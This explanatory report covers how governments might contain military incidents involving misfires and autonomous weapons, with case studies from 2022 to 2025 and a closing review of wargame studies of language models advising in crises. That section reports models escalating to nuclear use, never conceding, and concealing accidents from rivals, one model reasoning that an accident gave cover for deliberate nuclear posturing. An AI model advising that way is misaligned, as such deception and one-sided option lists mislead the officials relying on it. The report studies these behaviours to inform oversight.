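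Pakistan tracked the missile for less than seven minutes. India did not use its military hotline, and Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March. India's defence ministry acknowledged it on 11 March, two days after the launch, and called it "deeply regrettable", as DW reported in *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Before that acknowledgement, Pakistan had halted all flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put its frontline air bases on high alert until 14 March.

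India's explanation then changed. The ministry had blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but in Parliament on 15 March the defence minister left out those words and promised a review of procedures. The Wire noticed the difference at the time. In August the air force dismissed three officers for not following procedure, according to TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan*.

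More details emerged only because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. According to The Economic Times, the air force replied in March 2024 that its inquiry had heard 16 witnesses and found that the crew left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box before a convoy moved off. Sharma alleged that other officers had overridden on-screen safety messages and a bright red warning. The air force denied that the most senior of them was responsible and said Sharma had watched the whole procedure. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) quotes the air force as saying the launcher's commander had committed "an unsafe act of launching the Combat Missile".

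This is far from a malfunction. The Pakistani analyst Atia Ali Kazmi used the court papers to argue that nobody could call the launch accidental. Although human error was an embarrassing explanation, Indian officials had another reason to prefer it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had just sold BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and a technical fault might have put off further buyers.

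Within three days of the launch, Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry. Its Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022) lists questions, including how India prevents accidental launches, why the missile turned toward Pakistan, and whether "some rogue elements" had handled it. India held only its own inquiry. In August, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India had neither replied to the demand nor explained why it took so long to admit the launch.

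The obvious first task for a joint inquiry would have been to establish the missile's route. Pakistan's air force first detected the missile near Sirsa, while Indian officials placed the launch near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away. Comparing records might have settled the route, but it would also have shown India where Pakistani radar coverage begins. India had sensitive evidence too. MyInd's *BrahMos missile misfiring into Pakistan cost India ₹24 crores* (2023) reports that India told the court a court martial had been "inexpedient" partly for that reason. If the government was reluctant to show the evidence to its own military judges, it was unlikely to show it to Pakistan.

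Some of the physical evidence was ambiguous too. The missile came down away from any important target. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that its wartime route was loaded but its final target was not, which would fit an accident. Khokhar and Khalid consider an unauthorised launch much more likely, possibly by a crew that wanted to test Pakistan's air defences or provoke it into mobilising. They also report that much of Pakistan's strategic community suspected a deliberate probe. A harmless point of impact would fit a probe as well, because anyone testing a neighbour's reaction would want to avoid killing people. If an accident and a probe were equally likely to end in a harmless impact, the point of impact does not help to tell them apart.

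Pakistan's restraint did not depend on believing India's claim that the launch was an accident. Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) attributes the calm outcome to the missile being unarmed, the Pakistani military's decision not to allege intent, India's expressions of regret and a ceasefire holding in Kashmir. A senior Pakistani official told Khokhar and Khalid that his country had held back because there was no crisis at the time, and would be unlikely to do so during one. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023) reports that an Indian government lawyer told a court in March 2023 that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war".

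Pakistan will probably be more suspicious the next time India says a missile launch was an accident. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* reports that in May 2025 India deliberately fired cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, at Pakistan for the first time. A Pakistani officer who sees one approaching now has much better reason than in 2022 to assume the launch is deliberate.

### Deliberate "accidents" and state responsibility

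If governments readily accept accident claims, some states will stage incidents and call them accidents. A state could send an armed drone across a border, watch which radars switch on and how quickly fighters take off, and then falsely claim a navigation fault. AI makes this excuse easier to use because real AI errors can be impossible to explain.

Accepted proofs can also lose value once attackers know that open logs and a stand-down will calm the other side, because more of them will prepare both in advance. This is the change from 10% to 30% in the worked calculation, which weakened the evidence until an accident and an attack were equally likely. Checking for a pattern of incidents gives some protection against faked accidents, since one lost drone is plausible but a fourth on the same stretch of border in a year is hard to explain by chance.

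Another answer is to make the state pay for the harm whatever its cause. The 2001 articles on state responsibility by the UN's International Law Commission largely support this. They are not a treaty, but courts often cite them. Under the articles, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and there is no general requirement that the state intended the harm. It can plead *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond its control, but not if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A state whose navy sets a gun to fire automatically would struggle to use that defence.

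Under a 1972 space law convention, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed the cost of the clean-up without having to show fault, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half the claim. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would let the harmed state obtain payment while the states were still arguing about the software.

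Strict liability reduces the benefit of staging an accident but does not remove it. The American payment for Flight 655 was small beside the cost of a cruiser, and a rich government might willingly pay a similar sum to map its rival's air defences. Strict liability could also encourage silence. If the owner must pay as much for an honest accident as for a reckless one, it has more reason to deny that the system was its own, as Iran first denied firing a missile. Governments could reduce this incentive by agreeing on lower payments for states that report an incident within hours.

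Even if a state must pay for damage it didn't intend, its intention still matters to whether the other side may use force. In 2003, when the International Court of Justice decided whether the United States could claim self-defence against Iran, it gave weight to whether missiles and mines had been aimed specifically at American ships. Lawyers disagree about how far that reasoning extends. If it applied to the strait, South could immediately demand that North pay for the drone and the boat, but South's right to fire back would depend partly on what somebody in North had intended.

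## Choosing a response short of force

North says its gun fired by mistake, and South's ministers have to respond before they can tell whether to believe it. If they order a strike, they may kill people over a software error. If they say nothing, their own navy may decide that it has to protect itself. There are measures between a strike and silence that a government can begin before anyone knows what happened, and most of them don't require it to accept the other side's account.

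### The options, in rough order of pressure

| Response | How fast it can begin | What it signals | Sign that it is failing | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Within the hour | An objection, with room to settle | No reply, or the same conduct the next day | A leak makes the government look as if it hid an attack |
| Demand for an inquiry | The same day, though findings take weeks or months | Willingness to wait for facts | Wreckage or records disappear | The public takes a refusal as proof of guilt |
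| Apology or compensation | Regret within hours, payment after months or years | Acceptance of some responsibility | The other side rejects the wording | Backlash at home, or a quarrel over who fired first |
| Mutual pause in one type of system | Hours, if orders reach every unit | Both sides accept a military cost | A paused system turns up in the area | A suspected breach becomes a second incident |
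| Mediation by a third state | A day or two | Both want a way out | The mediator carries only repeated demands | One side uses the time to bring up forces |
| Alliance consultation | The same day | The harmed state has support | Allies disagree in public | Allied forces move closer |
| UN Security Council | One to several days | A bid for wider backing | A veto, or no agreed text | Public accusations make it harder to back down |
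| Expulsions and sanctions | Expulsions the same day, sanctions in days or weeks | A lasting penalty | The target absorbs the cost and repeats the act | Each side retaliates and contacts shrink |

Governments seldom use these measures one at a time, and they don't have to start with the first. An early case combined an inquiry, mediation and compensation. On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships sailing to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them, killing two fishermen. British newspapers called for war, and the Royal Navy shadowed the Russian fleet. With France mediating, the two governments agreed to an international commission of inquiry. Five admirals met in Paris and reported in February 1905 that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid £66,000. The danger of war had largely passed months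 before the report, within about a week, once both governments had agreed to let a commission establish the facts. This is encouraging for automated incidents, but the other side has to agree to the inquiry, and India did not in 2022.

Officials argue over the wording of an apology because it may later count as an admission of fault. The American ambassador signed a letter in April 2001 to free the crew of the EP-3. It said that the United States was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the aircraft's landing without clearance. China presented the letter as an apology, American officials said it was not one, and the crew left the next day. A payment can also leave fault unsettled if the payer calls it voluntary, as the United States did after Flight 655.

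A mutual pause is the least familiar option. One of the nearest recent cases is the 30-day pause in strikes on energy sites that Russia and Ukraine accepted in March 2025. Each soon accused the other of breaking it. A pause in using autonomous systems would have to cover something visible, such as every uncrewed vessel within 50 kilometres of a named point. In *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (2026), Saima Afzal, a researcher on South Asian security, proposes "decision buffers", mechanisms that slow down action at critical moments. Her article is commentary and does not specify how they would work, but this sort of pause would be one way to create them.

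Mediation is most useful when one government refuses to talk directly to the other. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980 and passes messages between the two governments. NATO members can ask for consultations under Article 4 of their treaty when they think their security is under threat. Invoking Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, is a much bigger step, but an opponent that sees allied officers meeting may not be able to tell which article they are discussing.

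Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a meeting about an American, Chinese or Russian system is unlikely to produce a binding decision. Governments can still use the meeting to put evidence on record. After a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States played recordings of his radio messages in the Council. The Soviet Union later vetoed a resolution on the incident, but other governments had already heard the tapes.

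Expulsions are quick, but a government that expels the defence attaché loses the officer who would have carried its next message, so it should expel someone else. Sanctions tend to outlast the crisis that led to them. A government can make this less likely by stating a condition for lifting them, such as access for investigators.

### Iran, the Black Sea and Poland

Iran shot down the American Global Hawk on 20 June 2019. People flew the drone remotely and people ordered the missile launch, so AI played no known part. After President Trump cancelled the strike, the United States called a closed Security Council meeting for 24 June and announced sanctions on Iran's supreme leader that day. It also carried out cyber-attacks, one of which reportedly damaged Iran's ability to target oil tankers. The response was therefore only partly non-military, because a cyber-attack on a military network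 is a military act even if it kills nobody.

The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump made a similar point, saying that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference" (Lin-Greenberg, *Wargame of Drones*, 2022). He also mentioned the Iranians a strike would have killed, so the empty aircraft was probably not his only reason for holding back. However, later events support the idea that the first death is a threshold. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and two days later the United States bombed the militia it held responsible. Within a week of that bombing, it had killed General Soleimani.

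The collision over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 led to a milder response. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador that day. On 15 March the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone, as did their most senior officers. On 16 March the Pentagon released video from the drone, an MQ-9 Reaper, that showed fuel spraying over it and a bent propeller. Russia had denied that the two aircraft had touched. Neither government announced any military or cyber retaliation, and American drones kept flying, though reportedly farther from Crimea. Russia gave its pilots awards. In July a Russian fighter damaged another Reaper over Syria with a flare. The protest and the video kept the incident small but did not stop Russian pilots from harassing drones.

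Poland's case is the closest of the three to an automated incident. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered the country during an attack on Ukraine. Many were cheap decoys that follow a route set before launch, an older form of automation, and there is no public evidence that AI chose their course. Polish and Dutch fighters shot several down. Poland used force, but only against machines in its own airspace. It responded to Russia with diplomacy, summoning its senior diplomat in Warsaw and asking for Article 4 consultations, which took place on 10 September. The Security Council met two days later. NATO also sent more fighters and air defences to its eastern members in an operation called Eastern Sentry, and Poland restricted flights near its eastern border.

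Nobody died, and the worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki, seems to have come from a missile fired by a Polish fighter. Russia said it had planned no targets in Poland and offered to consult. Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course, and it had warned Polish officers during the night. Trump thought the incursion could have been a mistake, while Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, insisted it was not. Poland's response did not depend on who was right, because shooting down the drones, calling in allies and strengthening air defences made sense in either case.

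MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* contrasts the drones that NATO countries try to shoot down with three crewed Russian jets, which allied pilots intercepted without firing after the jets entered Estonian airspace in September.

These incidents are most relevant to the loss of an autonomous system, because there too the owner loses equipment and not people. The owner might have less evidence than in 2023, when the Pentagon could publish the video because the drone had a working link to its operators, who could also say what they had done. A machine that had lost its link might leave its owner with no pictures and no witness. None of the three cases shows how a government responds when another state's machine has killed its people.

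### Experiments on lost drones, apologies and blame

Lin-Greenberg tested whether officers respond differently when an aircraft has no crew. He recruited 28 people with American military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. In the scenario, four teams had lost a Predator drone, and the other three had lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard.

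None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike, while all three that lost a crewed aircraft did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike regardless of which aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small study, but it cannot show how large the effect would be in a real headquarters. The players were also all on the American side. According to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), it remains an open question whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond the same way.

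The drone teams went beyond diplomacy. One moved its flights away from the border and recommended a public condemnation. Another proposed going to the United Nations, threatened sanctions, added fighter escorts and threatened force if there was another incident. That last threat would have left the team with little choice after a second loss. The third combined a diplomatic protest with a higher alert and a new reconnaissance flight, and the fourth planned a show of force. Players joked about burying the survivors and sending Katunia a bill, but they also worried that Katunia would take advantage if they did nothing.

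In the games, the teams that lost a crewed aircraft had also lost four people, so the results cannot separate the effect of having a crew from that of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. He varied whether the pilot had died, been taken prisoner or been rescued. Officers preferred harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. They seem to treat losing a drone as a different kind of event, not just one with fewer casualties.

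*Apology Diplomacy*, by Mattes and Weeks (International Organization, 2025), tested the effect of a Russian apology for invading Ukraine, an act far worse than a naval accident. In September 2022, 4,955 people in the United States read about an imagined future in which the war had ended and, in 2030, a new Russian president either apologised for the invasion and its atrocities or said nothing about it. When Russia was described as still undemocratic, the apology raised the share of people with a favourable view of the country from 23.6% to 67.1%. When Russia was described as having become democratic, the share rose from 51.7% to 82.4%. The apology also increased support for cooperation between the two governments by 15 to 18 percentage points, and it did not make Russia look weak. A second study of 2,852 people in February 2024 found similar results.

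The respondents were onlookers, and the apology came from a new leader for a war that a predecessor had chosen. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether South's ministers would hold their fire after North apologised for a gun. They are more useful for predicting how other countries would react. When Ukraine rejected the apology, 61.2% of respondents still viewed an undemocratic Russia favourably, compared with 74.6% when Ukraine accepted it. North might therefore gain support abroad even if South rejected its apology. Mattes and Weeks leave open whether an apology for a lesser, more excusable act would make a state look weak. Kitagawa and Chu note in *The Impact of Political Apologies on Public Opinion* that apologies to other countries often provoke a domestic backlash.

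In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public and varied a weapon's autonomy. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the human operator less if the weapon was more autonomous, but their trust in its reliability hardly changed. A government whose system has killed foreigners may therefore find it easier to persuade its own voters that no soldier was at fault. The victims' country may be much less forgiving, since it has little reason to care about the operator and may blame the ministers who put the weapon into service. The experiments did not measure opinion in a victim's country, so this last point is conjecture.

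### Does an empty cockpit make restraint easier?

Two incidents from 2015 give some of the clearest evidence that states respond with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. In November Turkey shot down a Russian jet. As Lin-Greenberg recounts, Russia answered with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. It also imposed economic sanctions, which it began to lift only after President Erdoğan expressed regret the following June. Russia had more at stake in the second incident, however, because one of the pilots died.

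The loss of a crewed aircraft does not always lead to strikes either. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance aircraft in 1969. President Nixon sent a large naval force but did not attack.

Those who expect more risk-taking point to the decisions that come before the loss. In 2016 CNAS (2017) surveyed experts and the public about confrontations involving drones and crewed aircraft in a disputed area. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports that almost 70% of those surveyed would send drones into the area, while 38% would send crewed aircraft. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* reports that 72% of the American public would shoot down a rival's drone there, compared with 45% for a crewed aircraft. After losing a drone, 23% would shoot down an aircraft in return, compared with 64% after losing a crewed one.

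Treating these shares as if they were chances gives a rough idea of how the two effects compare:

- **Drones:** 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.23 = about 12%
- **Crewed aircraft:** 0.38 × 0.45 × 0.64 = about 11%

On these figures, people's greater readiness to use and attack drones cancels out their greater restraint afterwards. AFCEA gives a smaller gap for the middle step, 71% against 58%, which would raise the crewed figure to about 14% and leave the drone figure at 11%. These calculations show that both sides can be right, because there can be restraint after each loss and still be many more losses. They can't settle the dispute, because survey answers are not probabilities of government action and may come from different groups.

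Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. He also thinks that repeated losses could bring a harsher response, especially from a state with few drones. According to MIT News, in his later book he describes the low cost of drones as a "moral hazard" and leaves open what greater autonomy will change.

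Shugart gives a reason to expect less restraint at sea. In missile warfare, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins, so a navy that believes the loss of a few drones is the start of a larger attack has a strong incentive to strike immediately. It would be responding to the attack it expects, so it would matter much less that the drones had no crew.

The restraint also applies to states that lose machines. When an autonomous boat is lost in an attack that kills sailors, only the sailors' state has lost people. Officers in the wargames who had lost a crew wanted to respond in kind. Sinking more uncrewed boats might not seem equal to the deaths, and the attacking boat's lack of a crew would then make retaliation against people more likely.

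### The strait, with no deaths and with twelve

The invented clash has killed six sailors so far. A different death toll would change which government has the harder choice. If the patrol boat's rockets fall into the sea, nobody dies, and South has lost a drone and a boat. If the rockets kill twelve of North's sailors, North's ministers must respond even though their own gun fired first.

| Time | No deaths: South chooses | Twelve deaths: North chooses |
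|---|---|---|
| First hour | Confirm North's message and hold the frigate back | Evacuate the wounded, keep the gun under an officer's control and ask South to recall its armed uncrewed boats |
| First day | Protest privately, demand a joint inquiry and propose a pause | Recall the ambassador, consult allies and request a Security Council meeting |
| First week | Agree who will examine the records | Exchange statements of regret, begin the inquiry and seek payments to the families |
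| In reserve | A public protest, then sanctions | Sanctions and expulsions |
| Main danger | North concludes that it can destroy South's drones freely | Public anger pushes ministers into a strike |

With no deaths, South's best course is probably to keep the dispute private for the first day. Both sides should observe the pause, with South switching off automatic return fire on its boats in the strait and North keeping the destroyer's gun off automatic unless it had warning of a real attack. The next day, South could fly another unarmed drone through the area, on a route it had announced and well away from the destroyer, to show that it had not given up its claim. One of Lin-Greenberg's teams similarly sent a second reconnaissance mission. If North fired on that drone too, private protest would have failed, and South should go public.

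A strike is likely to be the first option considered after twelve deaths, since four were enough for every crewed team in the wargames. A private protest would look absurdly weak. The alternative has to stop the boats from firing again and require a concession from South that the public can see. Recalling the armed boats would do both, and satellites could confirm their return to port. North should send its deadline, perhaps six hours, privately, because a minister who announces an ultimatum on television may feel bound to carry it out even if the boats are only an hour late.

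South's government will find it hard to apologise while its own newspapers report that North fired first. The two governments could instead publish statements at the same time, each regretting what its own system did and leaving the cause to the inquiry. South could make a first payment to the families within days, on the written understanding that the payment is not an admission of liability. If South refuses to recall the boats, North can impose the sanctions it held back. If a boat fires again, North could sink that boat and nothing else, as Poland shot down drones without attacking the country that sent them. That would be a use of force, so containment by political means alone would have failed, but no one in South would have died.

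This plan may fail once the first funeral is held. It is most likely to work if South acts before North's ministers have to speak in public, so South has a strong reason to recall its boats without waiting for the request.

### Signs that an incident has been contained

A ceasefire statement is weak evidence, since a government can issue one while it reloads. Outsiders and ministers can look for changes that are harder to fake:

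- Neither side has fired, rammed or jammed for at least 72 hours, although their forces are still within reach of each other.
- The ships and aircraft that arrived after the incident have left, and alert levels are back to normal.
- Duty officers answer each other's messages on time.
- Airlines and merchant ships use the area again, and insurers have lowered their war-risk premiums.
- Ministers have stopped setting deadlines, and the argument has passed to lawyers, engineers or a commission.
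- Systems of the same type have met again and nobody has fired.

The 72 hours are a rule of thumb. Quiet means little if one navy has left the strait, so the forces need to be within reach of each other and a second peaceful encounter is the best sign on the list. The list omits a formal apology because several incidents in this field ended without one that both sides accepted.

By these signs, the Black Sea collision was contained within weeks, although Russian pilots kept harassing drones elsewhere. Poland's incident also led to no exchange of fire with Russia, but another Russian drone entered Romania on 13 September, so the wider problem continued. The 2019 case is the most doubtful. The immediate danger of an American strike passed in June, but on 18 July the United States said one of its warships had brought down an Iranian drone in the same strait, which Iran denied. Three quiet days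 in June were therefore not enough to declare the incident over. Governments should keep the extra duty staff and any agreed pause in place until their machines have met again without trouble.

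## Checking the advice AI systems give in a crisis

Ministers in the strait example have a few hours to find something milder than a strike. Their staff may consult a decision-support system, software that gives people assessments or recommendations but does not itself act. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises cover the final decision, but software may still produce the list of options a leader chooses from.

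### How advice narrows a choice

An officer in South might ask a language model, "North has attacked our patrol boat. How should we respond?" Suppose the model returns three options: a missile strike on the destroyer, a strike on its base, or a blockade of the strait. The minister picks the blockade because it is the mildest. He has made the decision himself and may believe he showed restraint, but the options didn't include a joint inquiry or a pause in the use of armed boats.

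The minister's choice had narrowed before it reached him. The officer used the word "attacked" as if North's intention were known. The software left out most of the possible responses, and the two strikes made the blockade look moderate. The minister can ask for more options, but only if he notices that some are missing, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Human staffs leave options out too, but the separate staffs of three ministries will probably omit different ones. If all three ministries use the same model, the lists they receive may all lack the same options. Researchers have tried to find out which options models leave out by having them play leaders in invented crises.

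### Payne's tournament of February 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played itself once and each of the other two six times. The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

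In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options. The options appeared only as verbal descriptions, without the numbers Payne used for scoring.

| Part of the ladder | Options | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
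| Conciliatory | 8 | -95 to -5 | Symbolic restraint, a ceasefire proposal, complete surrender |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | All forces return to their pre-crisis positions |
| Pressure and conventional force | 11 | 3 to 100 | Formal protest, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Nuclear signals, a test explosion, one tactical strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | A strike on a homeland base, threats against cities |
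| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options in any game. The closest option they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times, or 6.9% of all choices. When a model stepped down, it used less force but conceded nothing. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or exceeded the score for a tactical nuclear strike. Payne counts this as nuclear use, but two of the higher options are only threats, so the number of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower.

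Deadlines seemed to make one model, GPT-5.2, much more willing to escalate. Nine games were open-ended and could run for 40 turns, while twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak score rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which lies between threatening cities and preparing to strike them. In one game over mining rights, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons, and ordered a tactical nuclear strike. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. However, the deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

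The tournament also simulated accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The affected player learned that the step was unintended, but its rival saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

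No model told its rival that an accident had been unintended, although the prompts had raised the possibility. In one case, Claude reasoned that its rival might think the accident was planned, which would give Claude cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Models tended to attribute their rivals' accidents to the rivals' character. The accident rule led to two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen actions scored at 725 and 950, and the program raised both to 1000. Gemini chose the third war deliberately. A few of the paper's footnotes still describe the two raised actions as GPT-5.2's own choices.

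### What the menu and the prompts contributed

Payne suggests that no model made a concession because training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or because the models may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation. The game's rules may be a simpler explanation. In each turn, the side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that proposed a ceasefire while its rival did nothing would therefore lose territory. The models could not see the formula, but they saw how the territory changed after each turn.

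The prompts also encouraged escalation. In the alliance scenario, players read that backing down would look weak and drive allies away. Gemini launched its all-out war by the fourth turn of a scenario whose prompt included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." A person might have done the same after reading that, but no humans played the game for comparison.

The menu also lacked several measures that have helped contain real incidents, such as mediation and joint inquiries. It included protests, sanctions and a ceasefire proposal, but grouped the ceasefire proposal with withdrawals and surrenders. Players could not ask a question and wait for the reply before acting, because each side saw the other's messages only on the next turn.

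The tournament is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would advise a real government to make a concession, but better evidence that models accept the premise they are given. After a deadly clash, an officer might well describe the stakes much as Payne's prompts did, with allies watching and time running out. It is also worrying that the models did not mention accidents, although the scoring gave them little reason to be honest.

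### Human experts and older models after a misfire

*Human vs. Machine* included human players, 214 national security experts in 48 teams, up from 107 experts in an early sample. The teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group.

In the first move, each team recommended how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers chose at random whether to describe the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The organisers then told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating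 whole teams and their discussions.

| Result | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon accuracy affected choices | No | No | No | No |
| Crew training affected choices | No | Yes | No | No |
| China's posture affected choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from the experts | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Aggressive second move after a restrained first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

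Overall, the models' recommendations resembled the experts', although GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to let the weapon select targets automatically, and after the misfire all three models favoured a surge in arms production more than the experts did.

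The experts were often aggressive too. Teams that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive again in 94% of cases, and most that began with restraint became aggressive after the misfire. The models did so more often, though the gap for GPT-4 is within the margin of error. A staff that relied on experienced people instead of the software would still need to check their advice.

Changes to the instructions had odd effects. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the instructions included these priorities. But describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices.

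In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Both studies are now dated, because developers have replaced the models several times. Later tests have found the same unpredictability, but more mixed results on how aggressive models are.

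### Newer models, and less agreement

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, published in August 2026, contains 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a named state and chooses among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, producing 380,560 responses.

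ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of its escalation answers, the lowest share of any model, and GLM did so in 23%, the highest. Both models are Chinese. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation 58% of the time. This qualifies Payne's result, because the benchmark offered restraint as an ordinary option that did not involve losing territory. But declining to escalate is easier than making a concession, and a single question does not build pressure as a long game does.

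The models' answers in the benchmark were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear answers when the question was repeated. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, so a consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one.

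*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) tested eight models in May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. In the English-language games, escalatory actions made up 10.7% of choices with neutral wording and 28.6% when the prompt presented American acquisition as a real possibility. The share rose for all eight models, least for Claude Opus 4.7 and most for Kimi K2.6.

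When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the rate was 10.9%. Adl and Williams conclude that legal framing strongly reduces escalation. But the rate was about the same with neutral wording, and they tested the legal framing as a separate condition, so the comparison does not show that adding a legal reminder would reduce escalation by a model already given the coercive version.

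The paper's data also need caution. It classifies only 2,185 of 3,615 game files as real calls to the models, and most of the rest came from a mock program that stood in for a model. The English sample still seems to include 317 mock games and 70 uncertain ones, about 15% of its files, so the percentages are approximate. The paper also reports 58 games in which the United States won concessions without coercion, but these are weak evidence that models sometimes concede, because 49 of them were in Danish or Chinese, and none of the files in those languages counted as real calls.

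A model's results in one test do not seem to predict its successors' results, or its own in other tests. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened to destroy cities in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was among the least forceful models in the benchmark and never chose nuclear use, and Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least in the Greenland games. The tests differed too much in design to show whether the models had become more cautious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than any in these four studies, so a government that adopts one would have to test it itself.

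### Where AI could help

A crisis staff has good reasons to use AI despite these results. The simplest is translation. A message from North might have to wait for a translator who knows naval terms, while a model could draft a translation in seconds and mark words with more than one meaning. The translator would then check the draft instead of writing one.

Software might also help catch false alarms. The crew of the Vincennes misread data that their own system had recorded correctly, and the Iranian crew in 2020 trusted a radar that was misaligned by 107 degrees. In both cases, a program that compared the operator's report with the recorded track, or with civilian flight data, might have flagged the mismatch. The program would have needed access to both sources and a warning that a frightened crew would notice.

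A model can also search through more possible compromises than a tired staff can. *Human vs. Machine* suggests that cheap simulated wargames could let governments try more scenarios and more ways to avoid inadvertent escalation. It also cites work in which AI assistants improved people's forecasts, and a 2022 system that reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game that requires cooperation and deception. These results are encouraging, but success at a board game is only indirect evidence that a model can find terms two angry governments would accept.

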